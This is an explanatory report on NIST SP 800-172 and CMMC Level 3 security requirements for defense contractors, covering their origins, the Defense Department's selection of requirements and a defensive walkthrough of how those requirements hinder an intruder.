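# NIST SP 800-172 and CMMC Level 3: security requirements for defense contractors facing state attackers

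## What are NIST SP 800-172 and CMMC Level 3?

NIST Special Publication 800-172 lists security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information and are likely targets of foreign intelligence services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published it in February 2021 with 35 requirements. The list is not binding by itself, but the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) made 24 of the requirements the top tier, Level 3, of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for checking contractors' security. To reach Level 3, a contractor must show government assessors that it meets those 24 requirements as well as 110 more basic ones. In July 2026 the Department suspended the program's next phase, the first in which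 it could have required Level 3 in contracts.

### Sensitive information on private networks

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard. NIST's examples range from names and Social Security numbers to critical defense information.

Contractors hold CUI because they do much of the government's work on their own computers. SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), mentions firms that process security clearances, provide cloud services, and develop satellites and weapons. A company that designs part of a missile needs the missile's specifications, and its engineers produce drawings and test results that are also sensitive. Contractors keep all of this information on networks that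 the government doesn't own or run.

NIST published SP 800-171, its first set of rules for those networks, in 2015. The 110 requirements cover subjects such as access control, staff training and incident response. The Defense Department made them mandatory through a standard contract clause, and by 2019 they applied to more than 60,000 companies.

### The thefts behind the stricter rules

In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from the computers of a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which does research and development for submarines and underwater weapons. The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* reports, citing American officials, that the data included material on a closely held project called Sea Dragon, plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines were to carry by 2020, signals and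 sensor data, and a Navy library on electronic warfare. Investigators attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency.

The contractor kept all of the material on an unclassified network, although the officials said that, taken together, it would count as classified. Chinese hackers had earlier taken designs for the F-35 fighter and the Patriot PAC-3 missile system, according to reports for the Pentagon that the Post cites.

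After several such losses, the Secretary of the Navy ordered a review. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) concluded that rivals had "stolen massive amounts of national security IP" (intellectual property) and described "a flood of breaches" among contractors. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report* (2019), notes that these breaches occurred even though the mandatory contract clause was already in force.

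When NIST released SP 800-172, it said that a 2018 hack had "directly inspired" its team's work, but did not name the victim. The submarine theft is a likely candidate because it fits the year and the kind of data. Ron Ross, the NIST computer scientist who led the writing, gave a wider reason in Washington Technology's *New cyber guidelines out for government contractors* (2019). He said that China and other nations had obtained military secrets through a series of attacks on contractors' unclassified networks over the previous 18 months. The Defense Department had asked NIST for help.

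Such thefts may have succeeded because the 110 basic requirements were too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, or because many contractors had never met them. The second explanation has some support. In a 2018 survey reported by Washington Technology, 45% of the small and mid-sized defense contractors surveyed said they had not read NIST's basic guidance, two years after the Department made it mandatory. The Post's account of the submarine theft, the best-known case, does not explain how the hackers got in, so that case does not show which explanation is right. The government addressed both possibilities with SP 800-172, which adds harder requirements, and CMMC, which checks whether contractors meet the requirements they have agreed to.

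### The attacker NIST has in mind

NIST calls this attacker the advanced persistent threat (APT). Ross and colleagues define an APT as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities by several routes, including cyber attack, physical access and deception. It seeks a foothold in the target's infrastructure to steal information, undermine or impede a mission, or position itself to do so later. It keeps coming back to these aims over a long time, changes its methods when defenders push back, and is set on keeping up as much contact with the target as it needs to succeed.

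That definition depends on the adversary's capability and patience. It does not require the adversary to be a state, though NIST's announcements refer to state-sponsored hackers. A criminal who meets a well-defended network can move on to an easier one, but an APT wants that particular network and will try a forged email, then a supplier, then an employee. NIST says plainly that it did not design SP 800-171 against such an adversary.

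Most CUI never attracts one. So NIST intends the enhanced requirements, its name for those that go beyond SP 800-171, only for CUI that belongs to one of two things:

- **A critical program.** Agencies define the term for themselves. For the Defense Department it is a program that significantly increases capabilities and mission effectiveness, or that extends the expected effective life of an essential system or capability.
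- **A high value asset.** This is federal information, or a federal information system, that fits at least one of three descriptions. It is of high value to the government or its adversaries; or the agency that owns it could not perform its primary essential functions on time without it; or it serves a critical function in keeping the civilian side of government secure and resilient.

The agency that wants the protection decides which programs or assets need the enhanced requirements, and NIST gives no guidance on the choice. The type of CUI does not determine it, so the same category of technical data may fall under the basic rules at one contractor and the enhanced ones at another whose data is for a more important weapon. Ross expected agencies to impose the enhanced requirements on only "a small percentage of programs and assets".

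### A strategy that expects intrusions

Ross and colleagues organise the enhanced requirements around a strategy with three parts, and label each requirement with the part or parts it supports.

*Penetration-resistant architecture* means technology and procedures that limit an adversary's opportunities to get into a system and stay there. One requirement allows only equipment that the organisation owns, provisions or issues to access its systems. An engineer cannot connect a home laptop, so an intruder who has taken over that laptop cannot use it to connect either.

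*Damage-limiting operations* are procedures for detecting successful break-ins and limiting their effects, including the effects of break-ins the organisation has not yet noticed. For example, contractors must train staff to recognise and respond to deception, breaches and suspicious behaviour, so that an employee who sees something odd on a machine reports it in time to disconnect it.

*Cyber resiliency* is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. (The 2021 edition calls this "designing for cyber resiliency and survivability".) For example, one requirement is to keep a trusted repository of approved software and configurations. If an intruder has tampered with a server, the contractor can rebuild it from a known good copy instead of trying to find every change.

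Some requirements serve more than one part of the strategy. Dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a critical operation, makes entry harder and limits what an intruder with one stolen account can do. NIST advises agencies to pick requirements from across the strategy, because choosing from only one part could leave the response to an APT unbalanced.

Two of the three parts deal largely with what happens after the attacker is inside, because NIST assumes that an APT may breach the outer defenses and plant malicious code however good the protection is. "The game is not lost after that initial penetration or breach," Ross said when NIST published the first draft. The defender's aim at that stage is to detect, mislead and impede the intruder before the important data leaves. This makes SP 800-172 odd to certify, since a contractor could meet every requirement, suffer a break-in,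 and still be performing as NIST intended. An assessor would have to judge how well the contractor copes with an intruder, which is much harder to observe than whether a safeguard is in place.

### How the documents fit together

SP 800-172 adds enhanced requirements to the basic ones in SP 800-171, and a contractor subject to the enhanced requirements must meet both sets. NIST derived both publications from SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls, on the principle that CUI has the same value on a contractor's server as on the government's own. Each has a companion for assessors, SP 800-171A and SP 800-172A. The procedures in SP 800-172A, which NIST describes as a flexible starting point, break a requirement into assessment objectives, which are separate statements that an assessor must find true.

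Each of these publications legally binds a contractor only once an agency writes it into a contract, grant or other agreement. NIST expects agencies to select requirements from SP 800-172 rather than impose them all. The requirements apply only to the parts of a network that handle the CUI in question or protect the parts that do. A contractor can therefore isolate that work in its own zone and leave the rest of the company under ordinary rules.

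The CMMC rule, a federal regulation, links NIST's lists to defense contractors' contracts. Its current text is in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The rule incorporates specific editions: SP 800-171 Revision 2, the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172, and the March 2022 edition of SP 800-172A. When NIST publishes a newer edition, contractors' duties under CMMC don't change until the Department amends the rule.

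### Blanks in the requirements

Several enhanced requirements contain a blank, which NIST calls an organization-defined parameter. One requires the organisation to assess the effectiveness of its security solutions in light of current threat intelligence, but leaves the frequency blank. Another requires that when the organisation finds an unauthorised or misconfigured component, it must remove it, quarantine it, or do both, as the agency selects.

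Under the 2021 edition, the agency fills in the blanks, ideally after talking to the contractor about what its systems can support. The chosen value becomes part of the requirement. Under the last public draft of the next edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), the contractor must set any value that no agency has set.

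Depending on these values, two contractors can meet the same numbered requirement and have quite different defenses. For example, meeting the first requirement takes a standing team if the blank is filled with "weekly", but only a meeting if it is filled with "every three years".

### The three CMMC levels

Program managers at the Department, or the offices that need the work, choose each contract's level based on the information the contractor will handle.

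| Level | Information at stake | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information that the government provides, or the contractor generates, under a contract | 15, from a general federal procurement clause | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor itself or a private assessor (C3PAO), depending on the contract |
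| 3 | CUI that needs protection against APTs | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a government team |

Level 3 differs from Level 2 in who does the assessment as well as in what it requires. Private assessors are paid by the companies they assess, while Level 3 assessments are done by DIBCAC, which is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency and so belongs to the Department whose data is at stake.

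### From first draft to suspension

NIST announced at a workshop in October 2018 that it would strengthen the CUI requirements against APTs, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 19 June 2019 it published a draft, SP 800-171B, with 32 enhanced requirements. Ross hoped for a final version within six months, but it took almost twenty. NIST renumbered the draft SP 800-172 in July 2020 and published the final version on 2 February 2021, giving agencies more freedom to choose among the requirements.

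CMMC moved even more slowly. The Department set up the program in 2019, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), but did not publish the current rule until 15 October 2024. The first of the rule's four phases began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on contractors' self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. From the second phase, due a year later, the Department could have required Level 3 where it saw fit. In the third, it intended to require Level 3 in all contracts to which that level applies.

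NIST issued Revision 3 of SP 800-172 on 13 May 2026, skipping Revisions 1 and 2 to match the numbering of SP 800-171. NIST treats it as the replacement for the 2021 edition, but the Department had not adopted it into CMMC when it came out, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). On 13 July 2026, the Department suspended the second phase. Contractors must still protect CUI and assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, and the government still carries out selected assessments against SP 800-171.

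## Which enhanced requirements did the Defense Department adopt, and which did it leave out?

The Department adopted 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. It set the values those requirements leave open, so they are the same for every Level 3 contractor. It left out the other 11, including those on deceiving intruders and making systems unpredictable.

### The 24 requirements in Level 3

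The table follows the regulation's text as it appeared in the eCFR in June 2026, but omits the prefix that the regulation adds to NIST's numbers. For example, threat hunting is 3.11.2e in NIST's list and RA.L3-3.11.2e in the regulation, where RA stands for the risk assessment family and L3 for Level 3. Eight of the requirements have no blank.

| No. | What the contractor must do | Value the Department fixed |
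|---|---|---|
| 3.1.2e | Allow access to its systems only from equipment and other resources that it owns, provisions or issues | No blank |
| 3.1.3e | Control the flow of information between security domains (zones under different security rules) | "Secure information transfer solutions", without naming any |
| 3.2.1e | Train staff to recognise and respond to social engineering, APTs, breaches and suspicious behaviour | On hiring, after a significant cyber event and at least annually; update the training at least annually |
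| 3.2.2e | Include practical exercises based on current threats, with feedback to trainees and their supervisors | All users, with exercises tailored to general, specialised and privileged roles |
| 3.4.1e | Keep an authoritative repository of approved system components | No blank |
| 3.4.2e | Detect misconfigured or unauthorised components automatically and deal with them | Remove them or quarantine them |
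| 3.4.3e | Keep a complete, current inventory of components with automated tools | No blank |
| 3.5.1e | Make systems and components authenticate each other cryptographically before they connect | Systems and components, "where possible" |
| 3.5.3e | Block components from connecting unless they are known, authenticated, properly configured or in a trust profile | No blank |
| 3.6.1e | Run a security operations center (SOC) | 24 hours a day, seven days a week; staff may be remote or on call |
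| 3.6.2e | Maintain a cyber incident response team | Deployable within 24 hours |
| 3.9.2e | Protect its systems if adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI | No blank |
| 3.11.1e | Use threat intelligence in risk assessment, to guide system design, monitoring, threat hunting and recovery | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the Department provides |
| 3.11.2e | Hunt for threats that evade existing controls | "On an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant" |
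| 3.11.3e | Use advanced automation and analytics to help analysts predict and identify risks | No blank |
| 3.11.4e | Record in its system security plan which security solution it chose, why, and the risk it determined | No blank |
| 3.11.5e | Assess how well its security solutions address the risks that threat intelligence points to | At least annually, or on receiving relevant threat information, or in response to a relevant incident |
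| 3.11.6e | Assess, respond to and monitor supply chain risks | No blank |
| 3.11.7e | Keep a plan for managing supply chain risks | Update it at least annually, and on receiving relevant threat information, or in response to a relevant incident |
| 3.12.1e | Conduct penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), using automated scanners and human experts | At least annually, or when it makes significant security changes |
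| 3.13.4e | Isolate systems and components | Physically, logically or both |
| 3.14.1e | Verify the integrity of software with cryptographic signatures or a root of trust (a highly reliable component on which other checks depend) | Security-critical and essential software |
| 3.14.3e | Bring specialised equipment under the enhanced requirements or put it on separate networks | Internet-connected devices, industrial control equipment, government-furnished equipment, restricted information systems and test equipment, among others |
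| 3.14.6e | Use information about threats and countermeasures to guide intrusion detection and threat hunting | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the Department provides |

The Department adopted all 15 of NIST's enhanced requirements on training, configuration management, incident response, risk assessment and security assessment. It adopted only one of the five on protecting systems and communications, and three of the seven on system and information integrity. Those two subjects account for eight of the 11 omissions.

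### What the Department wrote in the blanks

The 2021 edition, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, advises settling these values with each contractor, which a regulation that covers every Level 3 contractor can't do. Setting them by regulation makes the requirements comparable across contractors, since no program office can accept a penetration test every five years.

The Defense Department has set a definite time for six of the 16 requirements that contain blanks: staff training, the SOC, the response team, the assessment of security solutions, the supply chain plan and the penetration test. For the response team, NIST requires only that the organisation can deploy it within some period, and allows its members to have other jobs as long as they are available in time. The department set that period at 24 hours, so a contractor that discovers an intruder on Friday evening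 must be able to put its team to work by Saturday evening. It therefore needs people on call or an outside firm already under contract. If the department had chosen five working days, the contractor could wait until Monday to start looking for help, while the intruder continued copying files.

The Department's value can also weaken a requirement. For 3.5.1e, NIST left the agency to name the systems and components that must authenticate each other, and the Department named all of them "where possible". That covers more equipment than a short list would, but it exempts any machine that can't perform the cryptography. The requirement doesn't specify who decides what is possible. NIST warns that most current industrial control equipment and internet-connected devices were not designed with security in mind and often lack the necessary authentication. Some of them hold CUI, such as the specifications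 of a part that a machine tool is making. 3.14.3e would still apply to such a machine, and the contractor could meet it by, for instance, putting the machine on a separate network.

Several of the Department's values do little to narrow a contractor's choices. Requirement 3.1.3e has a blank for the secure information transfer solutions the contractor must use, and the Department filled it with "secure information transfer solutions". The isolation requirement, 3.13.4e, allows physical techniques, logical techniques or both. NIST's examples range from tagging data and restricting where it may go, to using virtual machines on shared hardware, to setting up a stand-alone enclave with its own computers. A contractor could meet the requirement as written with a technique from either end of that range, though the protection would differ greatly.

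Some of the timing is also loosely specified. Penetration tests are required "at least annually or when significant security changes are made". Read literally, this lets a contractor do either, although "at least" suggests that the Department meant one test a year as the minimum. The timing for the supply chain plan uses "and" where the timing for penetration tests and for assessing security solutions uses "or", a difference that may be deliberate or just loose drafting. Threat hunting has no set interval. The regulation says elsewhere that "periodically" means at intervals of no more than a year, but that limit doesn't clearly cover hunting on an "aperiodic" basis.

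### The 11 requirements the Department left out

The third column below shows what happened to each omitted requirement in the September 2025 draft of Revision 3, by Ross and colleagues.

| No. | What it would have required | In the 2025 draft of Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1e | Dual authorisation: two people approve critical or sensitive operations | Kept |
| 3.5.2e | Automated password management for components that don't support multifactor authentication or complex account management | Kept |
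| 3.9.1e | Enhanced screening of personnel, and reassessment of their positions and access to CUI | Withdrawn |
| 3.13.1e | Diversity among components, so that malicious code spreads less easily | Kept |
| 3.13.2e | Changes that make operations less predictable | Kept |
| 3.13.3e | Means of confusing and misleading adversaries | Kept |
| 3.13.5e | Relocation of system functions or resources at set intervals | Kept |
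| 3.14.2e | Ongoing monitoring for anomalous or suspicious behaviour | Withdrawn |
| 3.14.4e | Refreshing systems from a known, trusted state | Kept |
| 3.14.5e | Review of persistent storage, and removal of CUI that the contractor no longer needs | Same number, but now about refreshing information or generating it only on demand |
| 3.14.7e | Verification that critical software, firmware and hardware are correct | Withdrawn |

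The 2021 edition of NIST's SP 800-172 lists nine elements as essential to addressing an APT. Level 3 does not require three of them: dual authorisation for the most sensitive operations, periodic refreshing of systems to a known state, and deception. A fourth element is limiting persistent storage to isolated parts of the network, and Level 3 omits the requirement closest to it.

The omissions also fall mostly on cyber resiliency, one of the three parts of NIST's strategy. NIST labels diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation and anomaly monitoring as supporting only resiliency, and the Department adopted none of them. Level 3 still supports resiliency through the trusted repository and isolation, but NIST also labels both as penetration-resistant architecture. NIST advises balancing the three parts, but Level 3 leans heavily towards keeping intruders out and limiting the damage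 they do.

NIST also lists the effects each requirement should have on an attacker, under five headings: redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. Redirecting an attacker means discouraging the attack or steering it towards the wrong target. The requirements for diversity and deception both have that label, but Level 3 includes neither. The Department did keep two requirements for which NIST lists no direct effect on the attacker, on automation and analytics (3.11.3e) and on documenting security choices (3.11.4e). Judged only by NIST's labels for effects on an attacker, some of the requirements the Department dropped are therefore stronger than some it kept. The two it kept may still be worth having, because analytics help a security team handle an otherwise unmanageable number of alerts, and written reasons help the organisation revisit its decisions when the threat changes.

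Two of the omissions are less serious than they look in the table, because the 110 basic requirements already oblige a contractor to monitor its systems for attacks and to screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI. Level 3 adds a round-the-clock SOC to the monitoring but leaves out the deeper screening and scheduled reassessment of personnel. The basic requirements contain nothing comparable on deception, diversity or relocation.

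### Possible reasons for the selection

The section of the regulation that lists the 24 requirements gives no reason for choosing them. The Department's notice of the 2024 rule lists ensuring accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance" among the goals of the program's November 2021 redesign. That goal would favour dropping requirements that companies find hard to meet.

NIST's notes on the omitted requirements describe several difficulties of that kind. Smaller organisations may find diversity impractical, and different kinds of components can introduce their own vulnerabilities. Moving functions around the network burdens defenders as well as attackers, because defenders must update their tools and retrain staff as the system changes. Disinformation, one form of deception, requires coordination with the federal agency and a plan to limit how often authorised users come across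 the false CUI, since an engineer could seriously harm a weapons program by building a part from a decoy drawing.

Cost and difficulty can't fully explain the Department's choices, though. Dual authorisation doesn't require new technology, since NIST accepts procedural measures. The requirement for automated password management can be met with an ordinary password manager, and it applies only to components with limited account controls, such as a router with a single administrator account. The Department left out both but adopted the requirement for a 24-hour security operations centre (SOC), which needs shifts of staff or a paid provider.

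Ease of assessment may have influenced the selection. An assessor can check whether a SOC operates around the clock, but would find it harder to judge how much unpredictability is enough or whether a decoy would fool a foreign intelligence service. This explains the omission of deception and unpredictability better than that of dual authorisation, which an assessor could test by asking one administrator to carry out a restricted operation alone.

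### What NIST changed in Revision 3

The edition that replaced the 2021 list in May 2026 is about three times as long. The law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawals and significant changes to 12 others. With the original 35, that makes 115 numbered requirements, of which 103 remain in force. The *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* from ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents, gives the total as 115, which probably includes the withdrawn requirements. The September 2025 draft has 114 numbered requirements, 102 of them in force, so NIST apparently added one before publication.

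NIST highlights the draft's expansion in access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chain security. Access control grew from three requirements to 16, and system and communications protection from five to 16. The 2021 edition had no requirements in four of its 14 families (audit and accountability, maintenance, media protection, and physical protection). The draft adds 11 requirements to those four. It also creates three new families, for planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk management, to match the families in Revision 3 of SP 800-171.

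NIST attributes part of the growth to "the expansion of security objectives to include integrity and availability". Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2021 edition's statement of purpose already named both alongside confidentiality. However, a footnote in that edition put attacks on the integrity and availability of CUI itself outside the publication's "explicit purpose", and the draft of Revision 3 repeats the footnote almost word for word. The list of requirements now includes protection against denial-of-service attacks, tests of backups, and recovery of systems after a disruption, none of which had its own requirement in 2021.

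The new edition also gives each requirement a title and a longer number. Dual authorisation, formerly 3.1.1e, is now 03.01.01E. Ross and colleagues warn that an enhanced requirement doesn't necessarily enhance the SP 800-171 requirement with the matching number. Dual authorisation, for example, enhances 03.01.02, not 03.01.01.

The withdrawals fall mainly on requirements that the Department had adopted. In the draft, nine of the 12 withdrawn requirements are among Level 3's 24:

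- information flow between security domains (3.1.3e)
- the authoritative repository (3.4.1e)
- the response to adverse information about personnel (3.9.2e)
- the documentation of security choices (3.11.4e)
- the assessment of security solutions (3.11.5e)
- both supply chain requirements (3.11.6e and 3.11.7e)
- specialised equipment (3.14.3e)
- threat indicators (3.14.6e)

According to the draft, NIST withdrew requirements because they were no longer relevant or because other requirements now cover them. For example, a successor called "Centralized Repository" covers part of the old repository requirement, and seven other requirements in the two publications cover the rest.

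Eight of the 11 requirements that the Department left out keep their numbers in the draft, and NIST expanded on some of them. Dual authorisation grew from one requirement to five, including separate ones for system changes, audit records, wiping storage media and deleting backups. Deception gained requirements for decoys and for "tainting", or planting data that alerts its owner if stolen. NIST says it based additions partly on recent threat intelligence and data from actual attacks. But the draft doesn't link any requirement to a particular attack, so it is hard to tell how far the evidence supports these additions over the Department's narrower selection.

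### Why Level 3 stays with the 2021 edition

Level 3 stays tied to the 2021 edition because the regulation incorporates that edition by reference, a procedure that makes an outside document part of a rule. The Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation of one specific edition. According to the Department's notice, updates to the rule for new standards and threats will go through the appropriate rulemaking process, and Wiley reports that the Department intends to update CMMC's security requirements this way.

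To adopt the final edition, the Department would have to change more than the date in the regulation. The regulation prints the 24 requirements in its own table under the old numbers, and if the final edition withdrew the same requirements as the draft, nine of those numbers now refer to withdrawn requirements. The Department would also have to choose again from about 100 requirements and fill in far more blanks. The draft contains more than 120 blanks, and NIST assigns none of the values.

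Another obstacle is that NIST designed the new edition of SP 800-172 to supplement SP 800-171 Revision 3, while CMMC uses Revision 2. Some of what NIST removed from SP 800-172 is now in SP 800-171 Revision 3. The clearest example is supply chain risk, which has a family of requirements in that revision but not in Revision 2. If the Department updated only the enhanced requirements, Level 3 could lose its requirement for a supply chain plan. If it updated both publications, the change would also affect every contractor at Level 2.

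*Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* notes that an agency can write the newer protections into an individual contract if it wants them sooner. For example, a missile program's contract could require decoys or dual authorisation, but a Level 3 certificate would not show whether the contractor had them.

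## How does the required architecture keep an intruder out and contained?

Twelve of the 24 Level 3 requirements concern which machines may connect to a contractor's network, what software they run and where information may travel. NIST labels all 12 as penetration-resistant architecture.

Suppose a company designs missile parts. Its staff use an office network for email and accounting, and its engineers keep the drawings on a separate design network. An intruder working for a foreign intelligence service wants the drawings and has tricked an engineer into typing her password into a fake login page. SP 800-171 already requires a second proof of identity for logging in over a network, so suppose she also approved the login prompt on her phone.

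### Logging in from an unapproved computer

The intruder first tries the company's virtual private network (VPN) gateway, which lets staff connect from home. The intruder has a correct password but is using their own computer, and requirement 3.1.2e allows access only from equipment that the company owns, provisions or issues.

The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide*, which explains each Level 3 requirement with examples, describes one way to enforce this. A company installs certificates (cryptographic identity documents) on its own computers and sets the VPN to admit only machines that have one. In its offices, it puts all other devices on a separate network that connects only to the internet. An assessor may ask the company to demonstrate that a personal device is refused when it tries to connect.

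Requirement 3.5.1e has the laptop and the gateway authenticate each other. The gateway sends its certificate to the laptop, which verifies it and then sends its own. At each login, both sides also produce a new proof that they hold the secret keys belonging to their certificates, so an intruder can't get in by replaying a recording of an earlier login. Because the laptop checks the gateway, a fake gateway can't pose as the real one. NIST wants the secret key kept in suitably secure storage. One option is a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can use a key without revealing it, which makes the key much harder to steal than a password.

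Requirement 3.5.3e adds a check on the machine's condition. In one of the guide's examples, an access control system checks each computer for the company's certificate, installs any missing patches, and confirms that the firewall is on and the right security policies are in place. It blocks any computer that fails these checks.

So the stolen password doesn't work from the intruder's computer. The wording of two of these requirements leaves gaps, though:

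- **"Provisioned" covers a lot.** The guide says a company can provision a device through a policy or an agreement, without configuring it directly. A firm that handles the contractor's audit logs can therefore connect its own machines under a contract, with technical limits on what they can reach. An intruder who takes over one of those machines starts with an approved connection.
- **3.5.3e gives alternatives.** A component may connect if it is known, authenticated, properly configured "or in a trust profile", according to the regulation's text in the eCFR. Read literally, a known laptop with years of missing patches qualifies. The contractor may also enforce the rule with a written procedure instead of an automatic block.

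### Taking over an approved laptop

The intruder next emails the engineer an attachment that runs malicious code on her company laptop. The laptop has a valid certificate, so the network accepts it. NIST also allows contractors to authenticate devices only periodically or when they first connect, since checking at every connection point may be impractical. The company now has to notice that something on the laptop has changed.

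Requirement 3.4.1e, one of three that work together here, has the company keep a trusted repository of approved components. The guide describes a build team that stores a master copy of each standard configuration, restricts access to it and logs every use. The team can record a hash of each file, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Spare hardware should be kept in containers with tamper-evident seals, and people who don't manage the repository should check the seals and hashes.

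Under 3.4.3e, automated tools keep an inventory of everything on the network by collecting data from switches, routers and other machines. The inventory can reveal an unapproved device, such as a small computer that a visitor has plugged in behind a printer. Under 3.4.2e, another tool compares each machine with its approved configuration. If malicious code has changed a system file or turned off a security setting, the tool can take the machine offline, quarantine it or alert a technician, who can rebuild it from a master copy.

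Under the Department of Defense's guide, a quarantined component can stay on the network as long as it temporarily can't process, store or transmit CUI. The engineer's laptop might lose access to the drawings but still be able to reach other office computers, and the intruder could use it to attack one that isn't in quarantine.

Under requirement 3.14.1e, the company must check its software with cryptographic signatures or a root of trust. With a root of trust, checking begins when the machine starts. The trusted component verifies the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then does the same for the next until the operating system has loaded. This makes it hard for an intruder to hide beneath the operating system, where ordinary security tools may not scan. The guide calls for repeating the verification every time the software runs.

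One company in the guide goes further and blocks any program whose hash isn't in its approved library. That would probably stop a malicious program in the attachment. But the requirement covers only critical and essential software, so another contractor could comply by verifying its operating system and design program while still letting unknown programs run.

Even the strict version can miss an intruder who uses software already on the computer. Operating systems come with tools for running scripts and managing other computers, and those tools match their approved hashes. If the intruder uses them from the engineer's account without changing any settings, the comparison with the master copy shows no differences. The company's monitoring staff and threat hunters then have to spot the unusual behaviour.

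### Reaching the design network

How far the intruder gets beyond the laptop depends mostly on how the company has isolated the design network. Requirement 3.13.4e accepts physical techniques, logical techniques or both. The examples in the first two columns come from NIST.

| Type of isolation | Example | What the intruder can do from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Virtual networks or virtual machines keep CUI apart from other data on shared equipment | Use any connection open to the engineer, or attack the equipment that enforces the separation |
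| Partly physical | Engineers use a virtual desktop that allows no file transfer without two people's approval | See what the engineer can see, but not copy the files directly |
| Completely physical | A stand-alone network has its own computers and no link to any other network | Nothing directly; the intruder needs another way in, such as an insider or an infected USB stick |

Logical isolation depends on the security of the software that enforces it. If an office server and a design server are virtual machines on the same computer, a flaw in the software that separates them could let an intruder cross from one to the other. Anyone who controls the host computer may be able to reach both. NIST warns that the isolation technology could become a high-value target and advises organisations to consider how trustworthy it is.

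An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can still take a screenshot of any drawing she opens on the virtual desktop. It would be hard to steal as much data this way as the hackers took in the 2018 submarine case, but the intruder might need only a few drawings of one important part.

Complete physical isolation would stop this intruder at the laptop, but the engineer would need a second computer and couldn't work on the drawings from home. The company would also have to carry software updates and outside data into the design network by hand, and each delivery could introduce malicious code.

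### Going through the factory

The drawings may also exist outside the design network, because a milling machine needs the dimensions of the part it is cutting. NIST wrote in 2021 that connections to factory machines were generally unencrypted, unmonitored and unlogged. That makes the machines attractive targets for an intruder, who can read CUI on a machine or use the machine to attack the systems that send it work.

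Under 3.14.3e, the contractor must apply the enhanced requirements to specialised equipment or put it on a separate network. If a machine can't meet a requirement itself, the guide allows an intermediary device to meet it instead. In the guide's example, a company can't reconfigure government-supplied equipment, so it places a bastion host (a hardened computer that controls access) between that equipment and the network. An intruder must then get past the bastion host to reach the weaker equipment.

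The assessment objectives for this requirement appear to contain a drafting error. The requirement joins its two options with "or", but the guide's objectives join them with "and". Read literally, the second objective also requires separate networks for everything *except* the specialised equipment. The Department is very unlikely to have meant that, although the guide calls these criteria authoritative.

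### Getting the drawings out

If the company chose logical isolation and the engineer's account can open the files from her laptop, the intruder still has to send them out. Requirement 3.1.3e calls for secure transfer solutions to control what passes between security domains.

In the guide's example, a company tags every file that contains CUI. A device at the edge of the protected zone checks all outbound traffic for these tags. It lets a tagged file through if the file is going to another zone with sufficient certification, and otherwise blocks and logs the transfer. At the missile company, such a device would stop the intruder from sending a tagged drawing to an outside server, and the log entry might be the first sign of the break-in.

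This method depends on the tag. A screenshot of the drawing may not carry one, and a text file with the dimensions copied into it would not either. A contractor could also filter by content, but an intruder can encrypt or disguise the material before sending it.

NIST also mentions hardware that lets information flow in only one direction. If a link carried data only into the design network, the intruder couldn't use it to send the drawings out in any form. But the company has to send drawings to its factory and customers, so it needs some outbound route. Under the requirement, the contractor decides how tightly to restrict that route.

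### Arriving with a supplier's update

Instead of attacking the engineer, the intruder could tamper with a product the company buys. The two supply chain requirements, 3.11.6e and 3.11.7e, address this risk and others, such as counterfeit parts and theft.

In the guide, a contractor subscribes to reports on supply chain attacks, ranks the risks to its own suppliers and decides how to respond to each. When a supplier discovers it has been attacked, the contractor's security team meets with it to find out whether any delivered products could be corrupted, and updates its supply chain risk plan. The plan covers suppliers of IT products and services, including cloud services.

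These duties can shorten the time between a supplier's discovery and the contractor's response. They don't block anything, so a contractor with an excellent plan could still install a malicious update on the day it comes out.

The technical controls may not stop a malicious update either. An intruder who breaks into a software company can insert malicious code before the company signs the update. The signature is still valid, because it only shows who signed the software and that nobody has altered it since. Once the contractor's build team adds the update to the repository, the malicious version becomes the approved one, and the detection tool will flag the machines that haven't installed it.

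### What the omitted requirements would have added

Five of the 11 requirements that the Department left out bear directly on this example. Two of them would have made a large difference.

**Refresh from a trusted state (3.14.4e).** The company would rebuild selected machines from a trusted copy on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspected a problem, because, as NIST points out, it is often difficult to tell whether a machine has been compromised. If the company rebuilt the engineer's laptop every week, the intruder would have to break in again every week and risk detection each time. Level 3 already requires the repository the company could rebuild from, but doesn't require the company to rebuild a machine that appears healthy.

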